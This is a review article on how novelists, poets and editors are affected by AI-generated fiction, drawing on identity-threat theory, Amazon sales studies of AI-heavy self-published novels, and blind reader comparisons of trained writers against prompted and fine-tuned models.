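# How creative writers and editors respond to competition from AI-generated writing

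## What writers' professional identity consists of and how it can be threatened

Creative writers, who produce novels, stories, poems, scripts and literary essays, competed only with one another until recently. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also competed with AI systems that produce the same kinds of text in seconds and at very little cost. Some of that text sells, and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found that readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred short passages from a specially trained AI system to passages by writers with the same training. This competition can cost writers money, and it can also make them less sure what their skill is and make editors less sure of their own judgment.

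### How someone comes to count as a writer

Novelists, unlike doctors and lawyers, don't need a licence to practise. The trade comes to recognise someone as a writer through a series of choices made by other people. Magazine editors pick a few stories from many submissions. A literary agent, who sells manuscripts to publishers for a commission, agrees to represent the author. A publisher offers a contract, and prize juries and fellowship committees then select from published work.

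The 28 writers recruited as experts for *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) show what such a record looks like near the start of a career. All but one held or were studying for an MFA (Master of Fine Arts), the main graduate degree in creative writing in the United States. Nearly all had published in literary magazines such as *The Yale Review* and *The Missouri Review*. Some went on to win a Pushcart Prize or a Stegner Fellowship, edit magazines, or sign with large publishers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon treated this record as grounds for trusting them to judge prose. The literary world generally does the same, relying on people who have proved they can write to select and teach others.

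An MFA helps a writer's standing, though it isn't compulsory. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that when *The New Yorker* named twenty leading fiction writers under forty in 2010, seventeen had the degree. They also quote the agent Gail Hochman, who looks favourably on applicants with an MFA because "it shows they're serious about their writing". Self-publishing lets authors bypass all these gatekeepers. They can put a book on Amazon's Kindle store without any editor's approval, and their standing then depends on buyers and reviews. A self-published author may have thousands of loyal readers without any literary reputation, and a poet may win several prizes but have few readers.

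### What authors live on

Few authors live on their writing. *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022) surveyed members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which commissioned the research. Among people who spend at least half their working time writing, median earnings from self-employed writing were £7,000 a year, down from £17,608 in 2006 after adjusting for inflation. Only 19% of this group earned their whole income from writing, down from 40% in 2006. The top tenth of authors received about 47% of total earnings.

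About 60,000 authors received the survey and 2,759 replied, according to the British trade magazine The Bookseller, and Thomas and colleagues warn that each wave reached a different mix of people. The median covers earnings from all kinds of self-employed writing. In November 2026, *When can writers quit their day job?* (2026), by the literary agent Ed Wood, still used the figure but described it too narrowly, as earnings from books. Wood adds that most advances, which publishers pay up front and recover from royalties, are below the minimum wage.

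The survey closed in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, so AI chatbots did not cause the decline. Most writers who now report losing income to AI were already earning little from writing.

Writers make up the difference with other work, typically teaching, editing, journalism or copywriting (text for advertisements and businesses), and with partners' earnings. An MFA helps here too, since American universities accept it as a qualification for a professorship in creative writing. The work that pays a writer is therefore often not the work the writer identifies with. A novelist whose copywriting clients switch to AI keeps the same readers but may well lose the money that paid for time to write the next novel.

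### Professional identity and threats to it

Professional identity is a person's understanding of themselves as a member of an occupation, including the skills and values that set its members apart. *Epistemic Flux* (Dowsett, Maiden and van Werven, 2024), a study of 56 professional designers, draws on earlier research holding that people come to define themselves by what they do at work. The skills writers value most depend on the kind of writing they do. Writers of English-language literary fiction generally prize precision of language, style and nuance of character, according to *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of writers using AI as a co-author. American writing programmes have encouraged similar priorities. The critic Mark McGurl, whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite, traces how "Find your voice" replaced "Show, don't tell" as the programmes' slogan in the 1960s and 1970s. A machine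 that can reproduce a voice on request can threaten the identity of writers with that training, because it comes close to the main skill they went to graduate school to develop. An author of romance serials who takes pride in pace and in knowing what readers want has a different identity to defend.

In *Under Threat*, the management scholar Jennifer Petriglieri (2011) gives the usual definition of a threat to such an identity: an experience that a person appraises as indicating potential harm to "the value, meanings, or enactment of an identity". Value is the esteem the identity carries, meanings are what the person takes it to stand for, and enactment is the chance to keep practising it. A screenwriter whose commissions stop faces harm to enactment, even if people still admire screenwriters. A poet who sees a chatbot produce a passable copy of their style may question what that style was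 worth, even if they keep every commission.

Whether an event threatens someone's identity depends on how that person appraises it. The researcher Vough says in George Mason University's *What happens when you can't be yourself at work* (2023) that conditions that threaten one member of a group may not trouble another. How well an AI system writes therefore does not by itself determine how threatened a given writer will feel.

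### What AI puts at risk

Writers' complaints about AI tend to run together four things that can come apart: income, distinctiveness, judgement and the trust of readers.

Writers lose income when clients or readers buy AI-generated text instead of theirs. They also become less distinctive when other people can get text in a similar style without them. One of the fiction writers whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A respondent to the survey *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) feared that texts in general would become more alike and sound "lifeless, correct yet missing a soul".

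Editors and teachers depend on their judgement of writing. One of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviewees, after learning which passages had come from AI, expected to have to run all their students' work through checking software. Readers can also lose trust in writing that involved no AI. Another interviewee had become "more paranoid as a reader, more suspicious", and thought people might stop picking up books by unknown authors. If so, this would hurt debut writers, including those who have never used AI, while a famous novelist might notice no change in sales.

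The threat to judgement is easy to confuse with a threat to creative self-efficacy, the belief that one can produce creative work. Psychologists tie this belief to a particular task and level, so a poet may feel able to write sonnets but not screenplays. Aesthetic confidence is a writer's or editor's trust in their own ability to judge writing and to tell human from AI prose. An editor who has never written a story can have a great deal of aesthetic confidence and no creative self-efficacy. Writers expressed both kinds of doubt in the interviews. One questioned their ability to write, admitting to "doubts about my own grasp over language". Another lost confidence in their judgement, having believed they could recognise AI writing and felt horrified to find they could not.

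*Expertise, Identity, and the Blurring of Everyday Work* (Dowsett, 2026) reports a survey of 209 creative workers. The more strongly respondents believed in their own creative ability, the less useful they found AI creativity tools, the opposite of what Dowsett had predicted. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the tools have improved greatly since then. It also did not measure whether respondents could recognize AI-generated work, and confidence in their own work is weak evidence that they could.

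### How people respond to a threatened identity

In Petriglieri's theory, people first appraise how serious a threat is and then respond by either protecting the identity as it stands or altering it. Holmes, Whitman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the social identity threat response framework*, set out three responses of each kind. The labels used below are Petriglieri's, not those of the writers quoted.

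One way to protect an identity is derogation, which means criticising the source of the threat. A fiction writer in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviews thought that some publishers might quietly adopt AI and that the literary community should shame them out of it. Another way is concealment, which means hiding the identity or toning it down. For example, a novelist with a day job at a software company might stop mentioning their novels at work. A third is positive distinctiveness, which means arguing for the identity's merits. Another interviewee suggested that readers might come to value fiction rooted in an author's own life, since living a life is something "ChatGPT can't do".

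A deeper response is to change the identity itself, which can happen in three ways. In meaning change, the person revises what the identity stands for. One writer set aside writing for publication and money and described writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking". In importance change, the identity keeps its meaning but becomes less central, as when a novelist who still writes comes to think of themselves mainly as a teacher. In exit, the person gives up the identity, as when a novelist stops writing and no longer identifies as a writer. *Will potential threats persist?* (Jia, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) reports on interviews with 18 Chinese creative professionals and describes a former programmer who had quit in the belief that AI would sooner or later take the job. Authors, though, can lose paid work without giving up the identity; a copywriter who loses every client can still be a poet.

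Petriglieri expects derogation and concealment to leave the threat in place, because they change neither the identity nor the attacker's opinion of it, while the other four types of response should end it. The evidence for this is thin. Holmes and colleagues analysed 84 written accounts of identity threats from American business students and working professionals, and only 28 responses fitted any of Petriglieri's six types. Of those, 25 were protective. The most common response, found in 24 accounts, was one the researchers had to add, which they called constructive action; 14 people ignored the threat. In six of the seven cases of derogation, the people involved said it had ended the threat, which hardly supports Petriglieri's prediction, though seven cases prove little.

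Dowsett and colleagues also point out that Petriglieri built the model from existing literature and assumed that people pick one response and keep to it, whereas the designers they interviewed combined responses that should be mutually exclusive. The management paper *Hitting Rock Bottom* argues that protecting, restructuring or abandoning an identity is unlikely to work when the identity is central to how a person defines themselves, as writing is for many writers. The model also has no obvious place for unions and copyright campaigns, which several of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviewees favoured, or for job crafting, the changes that workers make to their own tasks and working relationships. Its six types of response are useful for describing what writers do, but they are a weak guide to what will bring writers relief.

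### The technology in brief

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well how a passage continues. The model then generates new text by predicting one piece at a time.

In-context prompting means giving the model instructions and sample passages in the request, without changing the model. Chakrabarty and Dhillon gave machines and human writers the same brief, which contained twenty excerpts from a well-known author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the new passage's content.

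Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on chosen texts. To fine-tune GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the researchers bought the e-books of thirty living authors and cut them into short excerpts. They had the model describe the content of each excerpt, then trained it, one author at a time, to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose.

An AI detector is software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, or how much of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested one called Pangram on the passages from their experiment. It flagged 97% of the passages made by in-context prompting, 3% of those from fine-tuned models and none of those written by people. So passing the detector is poor evidence that a person wrote a text. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the test included only 150 short excerpts by skilled writers, and a magazine may have to screen thousands of submissions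 of every quality.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Kalau (2026), in *A study of nearly 15,000 self-published Amazon books*, reports that titles heavy with AI text made up a fifth of the books studied but earned barely an eighth of sales revenue. No survey of worried authors could have revealed this gap, but sales figures alone cannot show whether a buyer would otherwise have chosen a human author's book. If Pangram's results hold more widely, researchers who rely on a detector to sort titles will also miss most books by fine-tuned models.

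Readers in blind experiments do not know where a passage came from, so they cannot mark it down for being artificial. Chakrabarty and colleagues also registered their questions and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards. Their passages were at most 450 words long, so the preferences they found are good evidence about style and sentences but weak evidence about whether readers would finish a novel.

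Debriefing interviews, in which researchers reveal the answers and ask participants to react, show how writers make sense of an unwelcome result. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their 28 writers for about an hour each. Beforehand, they sent every writer fifteen comparisons that AI had won, ten of them against the writer's own work. This is a fair way to study the shock, but it doesn't reliably measure writers' general confidence or how long the shock lasts.

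Surveys can show how common a view or a reported loss is among respondents. However, people with the most to complain about may be more likely to respond, and a writer who blames AI for a year of low earnings may be wrong about the cause. Interview studies provide detail instead of numbers, and can trace how one person moved from refusing a tool to relying on it, or the reverse. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their findings rest on what participants said about themselves at a single point in time, and that they did not observe participants' work.

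Documented cases, such as a dispute over a prizewinning story, show what particular people did and what they lost as a result. They are a bad guide to how often such things happen, because a text becomes a case only if somebody suspects it. A withdrawn award shows how one jury acted under pressure, but not how many AI-written entries other juries have accepted without suspicion.

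## Sales data: how much AI-written fiction competes with human authors

Unlike disputed cases, sales records include books that nobody has accused of being AI-written. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels (romance, crime, fantasy, science fiction and the like) to daily Amazon sales up to 29 June 2026. The sales figures came from one of the five largest publishers, which tracks about 500,000 titles that make up roughly 95% of e-book sales by volume.

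The researchers chose the novels at random from those published between January 2023 and March 2026, roughly matching each genre's share of the market. They left out books that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, since these had practically no sales. They ran each chapter through Pangram, the detector from the earlier experiment with readers, which splits a text into stretches and labels each one. A book counted as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than 25% of its stretches, and light AI text if it flagged some, but 25% or less. No author in the sample told buyers whether the book contained AI text.

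### What AI-written novels sell

Books with substantial AI text, defined by a 25% cutoff, made up a fifth of the sample but accounted for 12.1% of copies sold and 11.3% of revenue in the months around release. Books with no AI text made up 62.9% of titles and took 72.5% of revenue. Those with light AI text sold almost in proportion to their number. The shortfall for AI-heavy books remained at a 50% cutoff, where they were 15% of titles and earned 7.1% of revenue. They also made up about a tenth of the top-selling 5% of books.

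These figures pool more than three years of data. AI-heavy books rose from 0.2% of the sample's sales in the first quarter of 2023 to 20.3% in the second quarter of 2026. But the sample includes only books published in 2023 or later, and readers still buy older self-published novels, so the AI-heavy share of everything they bought in 2026 must have been lower than a fifth.

A few of these books did very well. The top earner grossed $643,000 from about 80,000 sales in its first year, and eight books under one author name grossed $1.7 million in a year. Both figures are what customers paid, before Amazon's cut.

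The new books don't seem to come mainly from established authors writing faster. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 author names after their first book with substantial AI text. Of these, 450 had no earlier book in the sample. The other 374 averaged 0.314 sampled books a month before that point and 0.308 a month afterwards. Output rose for 287 of the 385 names that went on to release more AI-heavy books, but a rise is more likely in a group selected for continuing to publish. The sample also includes only some of each author's books, and a new name may belong to an established author. The romance writer known as Coral Hart reportedly used 21 pen names in one year. Amazon's limit of three uploads a day still allows more than a thousand books a year.

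### Whether human authors earn less

Books that sell poorly can still hurt other authors if there are enough of them. This effect, called market dilution, occurs when cheaply made books enter the market faster than demand grows, so each book gets fewer sales or less attention. Chakrabarty thinks this happens on Amazon when AI-generated titles that match popular search terms fill the list of related books, where a shopper might otherwise have found an unknown author (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*). This is plausible, but the researchers could not see which books Amazon showed to whom.

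Rogelberg illustrates the squeeze with the study's growth figures. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of titles with any sales grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Holloway's *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, a news summary for self-publishers, mistakenly gives these figures as percentages. It also mentions one novelist's steep drop in sales. The growth figures are weak evidence of dilution because the sample held only about 376 books at the end of March 2023. If authors had kept releasing books at the same pace, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold by March 2026. It actually grew 38-fold, so releases did speed up. But all the revenue in the first quarter of 2023 came from new books, whereas later quarters included books two or three years old, which usually sell less. Revenue per title would probably have fallen even without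 AI.

The study also compares books from different years more fairly, by adding up each book's sales over the same launch window, from up to a year of advance orders to 90 days after release. This avoids penalising newer books for having had less time on sale. The table gives average launch revenue per title by year of release, to the nearest $100, leaving out the few titles that sold nothing.

| Type of book | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
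|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | $23,900 | $24,300 | $19,700 | $15,500 |
| Light AI text | $16,900 | $20,200 | $19,200 | $11,600 |
| Substantial AI text | $5,800 | $11,100 | $11,600 | $11,500 |
| All books | $20,100 | $22,100 | $17,300 | $13,200 |

Books with no AI text earned 17% less in 2025 than in 2023. Their row matters most because the arrival of many poor sellers could lower the average for all books without reducing anyone else's sales, but it cannot explain this fall. The true fall may be larger, since the sales records begin in January 2023 and miss earlier advance orders for that year's books. The figure for early 2026 is lower still, but it covers only one quarter and may partly reflect the season.

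Median revenue for books with no AI text fell by only 4.6%, from $6,640 to $6,334, much less than average revenue did, so the losses were mainly among better-selling books. The average still falls by 16% after an adjustment that limits the influence of the most extreme values, so the absence of a few hits doesn't explain the drop in the average.

Books with no AI text sold 27% fewer copies each, while the average price rose by about 14%. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that demand for each book fell and that authors were not cutting prices to compete. Some readers may also have bought less because books cost more. The data do not show what authors earned or separate purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service.

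### Whether AI caused the fall

Authors broadly lost the most in the genres with the most AI, as would be expected if AI-written books took these sales. The researchers ranked the sampled books in each genre every week and recorded the top 25. By early 2026, AI-heavy books held more than a fifth of those places in four genres: mystery and thrillers, crime romance, fantasy and adventure romance, and general fiction. In each of these genres, books with no AI text earned 35% to 38% less per book at launch in 2025 than in 2023. The drop was 19% in sports romance, 8% in general romance and 4% in science fiction, where AI-heavy books held fewer of the top places.

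Fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror are the exception. AI reached this group later than the others and to a lesser extent, and revenue per book rose by 35% among books with no AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump in the market would have hit this group too. The pattern supports their explanation, but the comparison covers only eight genres, which differ in many ways besides AI. A fashion for one kind of fantasy could have caused the rise. This group may soon provide a better test, because AI-heavy books' share of its top places rose from 6% to 22% between the first and second quarters of 2026. If that lasts and dilution is real, human authors' revenue there should start to fall.

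The decline could also be partly due to authors starting to use AI. If some successful novelists did so, their books would leave the group with no AI text, lowering its average and raising the other groups' averages, even if every reader kept buying the same authors. Between 2023 and 2025, revenue per book did rise in the other groups, doubling for books with substantial AI text and growing by 14% for those with light AI text. The launch comparison doesn't follow individual authors, so it can't rule out this explanation.

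The rankings are weaker evidence than they seem. Books with no AI text held 88% of the top 25 places where AI-heavy books were almost absent from the catalogue, and 63% where AI-heavy books made up about a quarter of it. Some of that drop occurs because fewer human-written books are left to fill the places when more of the books contain AI text. The rankings also cover only the books in the sample and are not Amazon's own bestseller lists. The sample probably held about a dozen science fiction novels in early 2023, so all of them would have made the top 25.

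Kindle Unlimited subscribers can try an unknown author at no extra cost. In genres with more titles on the service, the sales lead of books with no AI text over AI-heavy ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller. This fits the idea that cheap, abundant books compete best where readers risk no money by trying them, but the comparison covers only six genres, and the researchers do not treat it as proof of cause.

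### How much detector errors matter

Pangram's developers report that version 3.3, which the study used, wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts and misses 0.14% of AI texts. If each stretch of text carried a 0.04% risk, a human-written novel of 200 stretches would have about an 8% chance of at least one false flag, which is enough to put it in the light group. That group may therefore include a fair number of books written entirely by people. The substantial group is more reliable, because scattered errors would almost never flag a quarter of a book. Even there, "AI text" can include human drafts edited by AI, because the researchers counted every label except "Human Written" as AI.

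AI books that the detector missed are a greater problem for the dilution claim, because cheap AI novels in the group with no AI text would lower its average revenue. The researchers calculated that, to explain the whole fall by 2025, undetected AI books would have to make up a third of the group if they earned as much as the detected ones, or 17% if they earned nothing. Pangram caught very few passages from fine-tuned models in the earlier experiment, so its developers' own error rate doesn't settle how many books it missed. Evasion on that scale still seems unlikely, though a smaller number of missed books could account for part of the fall.

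Misclassifying one book would hardly change the study's totals, but it could badly damage the book's author. The study names no books, but after interviewing Chakrabarty, the journalist Will Oremus reported in The Atlantic that the detector had classed about 60% of H.M. Wolfe's novel *Daggermouth* as AI. Wolfe denies using AI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) collects angry replies from readers on TikTok, several of whom object to relying on a detector at all.

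### A study that found no displacement

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) covers English-language Amazon e-books of every kind, including non-fiction. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Pangram detected AI text in the opening 1,000 words of over 60% of new books during 2025. That is far above the 20% in the study of genre novels, partly because Reimers and Waldfogel counted a book if Pangram detected any AI text in it, and included books that hardly anyone buys.

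The economists had no sales records, so they used the number of customer ratings to gauge a book's readership. AI books drew 61% fewer ratings than human-written books in the same category and month, although the gap narrowed each year. Most of the gap arose because weak authors were more likely to use AI, but even when the same author wrote both kinds of book, the AI books did worse. The increase in new titles did not measurably change the popularity of the top 200 books in each category and month. Below the top 200, the book at any given rank was more popular than the book at that rank before the increase. They estimate that AI books raised the benefit readers got from new releases by about 7% in 2025, which is modest given that the number of releases had tripled.

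Reimers and Waldfogel are much more reassuring about competition than Chakrabarty and colleagues. They find that the number and popularity of human-written books stayed about the same. In eight smaller categories, four of them fiction, authors who had started before 2023 published more from 2024 onwards. They conclude that AI has not displaced these authors.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An author can release more books while earning less from each, and may even release more for that reason. Reimers and Waldfogel also average the logarithm of ratings, which gives bestsellers far less weight than an average in dollars does. In the revenue data, too, the median book with no AI text lost little. The typical human-written book may well have about as many readers as before, while the more successful ones lose sales. A weakness of Reimers and Waldfogel's measure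 is that, for books only a few months old, it uses projections of their ratings six years after release.

There is strong evidence that AI-written genre fiction competes commercially. It has probably cost human authors money, but how much is uncertain.

### Market dilution in court

How much AI-written fiction competes with human authors could matter in copyright cases over the books that companies use to train models. American law permits some copying without permission as fair use, and courts consider whether the copying harms the market for the original. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors sued Meta for training its models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no real evidence of harm, but he wrote that market dilution, in which AI-generated works reduce sales of the originals by competing with them, could decide later cases. Chakrabarty and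 colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their results as evidence on market dilution.

An analysis in Lawfare argues that courts should not presume such harm, since new media have sometimes enlarged the market for existing works and made them more valuable. The sales study can't show whether AI has enlarged the market for novels, because revenue in the sample was bound to grow as more novels entered it. Lost sales also don't by themselves establish infringement. An author has no copyright claim over competition from a model that never copied their books, and the study doesn't identify which models produced the novels or the data used to train them.

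### What readers know and what they generate themselves

People who buy AI-written novels may not realise it. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text when they upload a book, but doesn't show this declaration to shoppers. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that secrecy may help these books sell, but acknowledge that they have no data to test this. Reviews of non-fiction offer a little evidence of how often readers suspect AI authorship. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 critical reviews of non-fiction bestsellers and found that 4.4% voiced this suspicion, mostly about books on AI. Such reviews don't show how many readers suspected nothing, and fiction readers may notice different things.

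Some readers generate fiction with a chatbot instead of buying it. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) analysed over 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to share them. More than a third involved fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction (stories about existing characters) and erotica. Some users repeatedly asked for variations on the same story, in some cases for months. Gupta and colleagues also describe a fan fiction writer who published a chapter every two weeks and felt insulted to learn that a devoted reader had been asking ChatGPT to continue the story while waiting.

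Sales figures don't count stories that readers generate at home, so they could understate the competition, though it isn't clear by how much. A small group of heavy users produced much of the fiction in the shared chats, people who share their chats may not resemble readers in general, and nobody knows whether they would otherwise have bought a novel. Readers also most often want a particular combination of characters and events in fan fiction and erotica, and a chatbot can supply it at once. Someone who wants to know how another person sees the world has less reason to switch to a chatbot.

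### Traditionally published literary fiction

None of these studies measures whether literary novels from traditional publishers have lost sales to AI. Only about 0.3% of the titles in the genre fiction sample were traditionally published editions. The literary fiction in the sample is self-published and grouped with historical, humorous and young adult novels.

The broader Amazon data suggest that new titles have increased less in literary fiction than in romance. In Amazon's "Literature & Fiction" category, the busiest month of 2025 brought 1.3 times as many new titles as the busiest month of 2022, compared with 3.1 times as many in romance. However, the category includes much more than literary fiction, and Reimers and Waldfogel caution that a book's popularity with buyers is little indication of whether critics would value it.

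One part of the sales study compares the wording of top-earning books with that of prizewinning fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched for phrases of at least five words that occur in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. Such phrases made up 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the 200 top earners with none, and 19.1% in 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary awards. Literary novelists seem to share fewer unusual phrases with other books, which may make their prose harder to replace. The measure cannot show whether readers would notice or mind a replacement.

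The two markets also overlap, because traditional publishers look for new authors among successful self-published ones. A traditional edition of *Daggermouth* was due in July 2026. Hachette cancelled the American release of the horror novel *Shy Girl* after similar allegations. A literary publisher still publishes only a limited number of novels a year, so AI-written books can't fill its list unless its editors choose them. An excess of AI-written work is more likely to hurt literary novelists earlier, when their manuscripts compete for an agent's or editor's attention.

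## Blind comparisons of prose by trained writers and by AI

In blind comparisons, readers judge passages without knowing who or what wrote them. This separates the prose from a book's cover, price and place in the search results, which also affect its sales. In the comparison most directly relevant to writers' expertise, 28 writers, nearly all from MFA programmes, competed against three AI models.

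Two papers report this contest. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used 131 general readers and settled each comparison by majority vote. Chakrabarty and colleagues used 516 general readers and analysed every judgement separately. Both papers use the same writers, passages and trained readers, so neither independently confirms the other.

### How the contest worked

The researchers worked with five doctoral students of English literature to choose 50 admired authors, including Virginia Woolf, Stephen King, Han Kang and Sally Rooney. They then outlined the content of one existing passage by each author. The outline of a passage from Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, for example, includes a phone call with a friend at the gym, the friend's disappearance after the September 11 attacks, and a narrator who keeps watching footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower. The task was to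 turn the outline into a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style, guided by the excerpts and style description in the brief.

The writers chose which authors to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 a passage. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 human passages. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author from the same brief. The researchers then paired every human passage with a prompted AI passage on the same content.

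For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors chosen from the 50. They trained each version to turn descriptions of short excerpts back into its author's prose. This method is called instruction back-translation because it starts with finished prose and works backwards to a request that could have produced it. The researchers kept the passage that the writers had worked on out of the training set. Each model wrote one passage, which was compared with each of the three human passages for that author, making 90 pairs.

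The researchers generated a new fine-tuned passage if the first copied the author's wording or left out required content, and they used the ordinary GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward phrasing. They mention no such corrections to the human passages, and one human passage that they print still contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". This difference may have given AI a small advantage on quality.

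Readers saw each pair in random order and judged either quality or fidelity to style. For quality, they chose the better-written passage, considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness. For fidelity to style, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers were the trained readers, three to a pair, and never judged their own work. The general readers were college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone had to explain each choice in a few sentences.

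### How trained readers changed sides

By majority vote, trained readers preferred the human passage on quality in 124 of the 150 pairs with a prompted model (82.7%). When the AI passage came from a fine-tuned model, they preferred it in 56 of 90 pairs (62.2%). The table gives the share of comparisons that AI won. The single judgements come from the paper with 516 general readers, and the majority votes come from the paper with 131. For prompted passages, the single-judgement figures are averages across the three models.

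| Readers and question | Prompted, single judgements | Prompted, majority votes | Fine-tuned, single judgements | Fine-tuned, majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, quality | 27% | 17.3% | 58% | 62.2% |
| Trained readers, style | 29% | 28.0% | 74% | 81.1% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 56.0% | 70% | 68.9% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 47.3% | 80% | 80.0% |

General readers already leaned towards AI writing on quality when the AI was only prompted, and had no clear preference on style. Fine-tuning moved both general and trained readers towards the AI writing, but only trained readers switched from preferring the human writing to preferring the AI writing.

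Among the prompted models, Claude won 43% of trained readers' individual judgements on quality, close to half, while GPT-4o and Gemini won 19% each. The researchers could fine-tune only GPT-4o, so its rise from 19% to 58% is the fairest measure of what fine-tuning added.

For passages in the style of the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte, readers' preference reversed after fine-tuning. In the prompted GPT-4o version, a man comes out to his family and friends by email, and the weeks that follow stretch out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three trained readers preferred the human version, and two of them criticized the noodle simile. The fine-tuned version is cruder and funnier, and compares the friendly replies to "a turbocharged Like button". It won all three votes against the same human passage.

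Across all readers, AI won more than half the judgements on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28. The exception on style was Tulathimutte, whose model won 18%. General readers made 63 of the 72 judgements on each author for each question, so these results mostly reflect their opinions. The amount of text available for training made no detectable difference, which suggests that having published few books gives an author little protection from imitation.

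### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. Trained readers preferred fine-tuned AI on style in 74% of judgements. The odds ratio for that result was 8.16, which could be misread as eight choices for AI to every one for the human, or 89%.

The difference arises because the analysis divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If *p* is the chance that a reader picks the AI passage, these odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)/*p*, so their ratio is (*p*/(1 − *p*))², the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 8.16 is 2.86, so readers chose the AI passage 2.86 times for every time they chose the human one, which is 2.86/3.86, or 74%, of the time. For quality, the odds ratio of 1.87 has a square root of 1.37, which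 gives the AI passage a 58% chance. The general readers' ratios of 16.65 for style and 5.42 for quality become 80% and 70%.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's 62.2% and Chakrabarty and colleagues' 58% describe the same choices, the first counted by majority vote and the second by single judgement. Trained readers made 270 single judgements on quality in the fine-tuned round, and about 156 of them went to AI. A majority vote tends to exaggerate a modest lean because a two-to-one vote counts as a complete win. If three readers each had an independent 58% chance of choosing AI, it would win the vote 62% of the time (0.58³ + 3 × 0.58² × 0.42). Real readers' votes aren't independent, since they respond to the same strengths and faults, but the exaggeration still tends to occur.

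The 95% confidence interval for that 58%, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 52% to 64%. This range is probably too narrow, because it accounts for differences between readers but not between passages. There was only one fine-tuned passage per author, and a different set of 30 passages might have done better or worse. The researchers planned to use a statistical model that also accounted for differences between prompts, but dropped it because it often failed to produce a stable answer. The result on style is much more certain than the result on quality.

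### What readers said they were judging

Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared the written explanations and found that general readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were "easier to follow". One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own sentences were famously long. General readers often called a passage moving or beautiful without explaining why.

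Trained readers wrote longer explanations than other readers, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and quoted the text more often. They discussed point of view, imagery and sentence rhythm, and marked passages down for explaining what a scene had already made clear. Two of them compared a pair of passages in the style of Annie Ernaux and independently criticized the same one because it said outright that there was a class difference, which the other passage conveyed through a girl's yogurt.

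Trained readers also agreed with each other far more than general readers did. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On quality, trained readers scored 0.41 for prompted pairs and 0.67 for fine-tuned pairs, while the 516 general readers scored 0.08 and 0.12. The general readers' overall preference for AI can still be real, since a large group can favor one side overall while its members disagree about nearly every pair, but it does not reliably predict what any one reader will like. Trained readers' agreement suggests that their training had given them shared standards, by which the fine-tuned passages were often better.

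The question may have favored AI, because language models are good at coherence and fluency, and the instructions didn't mention originality or surprise. A magazine editor looking for a new voice might choose differently from the same pair.

### Detection and cost

Trained readers seem to have disliked the prompted passages partly for the features that make AI text recognisable. The higher a prompted passage's AI-likelihood score from the detector Pangram, the less likely trained readers were to choose it. Clichés explained about 16% of this link. General readers showed no such aversion. After fine-tuning, the link among trained readers disappeared. Pangram flagged only one of the 30 fine-tuned passages (3%), and a second detector, GPTZero, flagged none.

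Detection has since improved, at least for text from general-purpose models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading models, given only a simple instruction, can identify AI prose about as well as specialised detectors. Two of them identified the right company for 98% of the texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Text from a model fine-tuned on one novelist may be harder to detect, since the fine-tuning removes many of the patterns that distinguish AI text.

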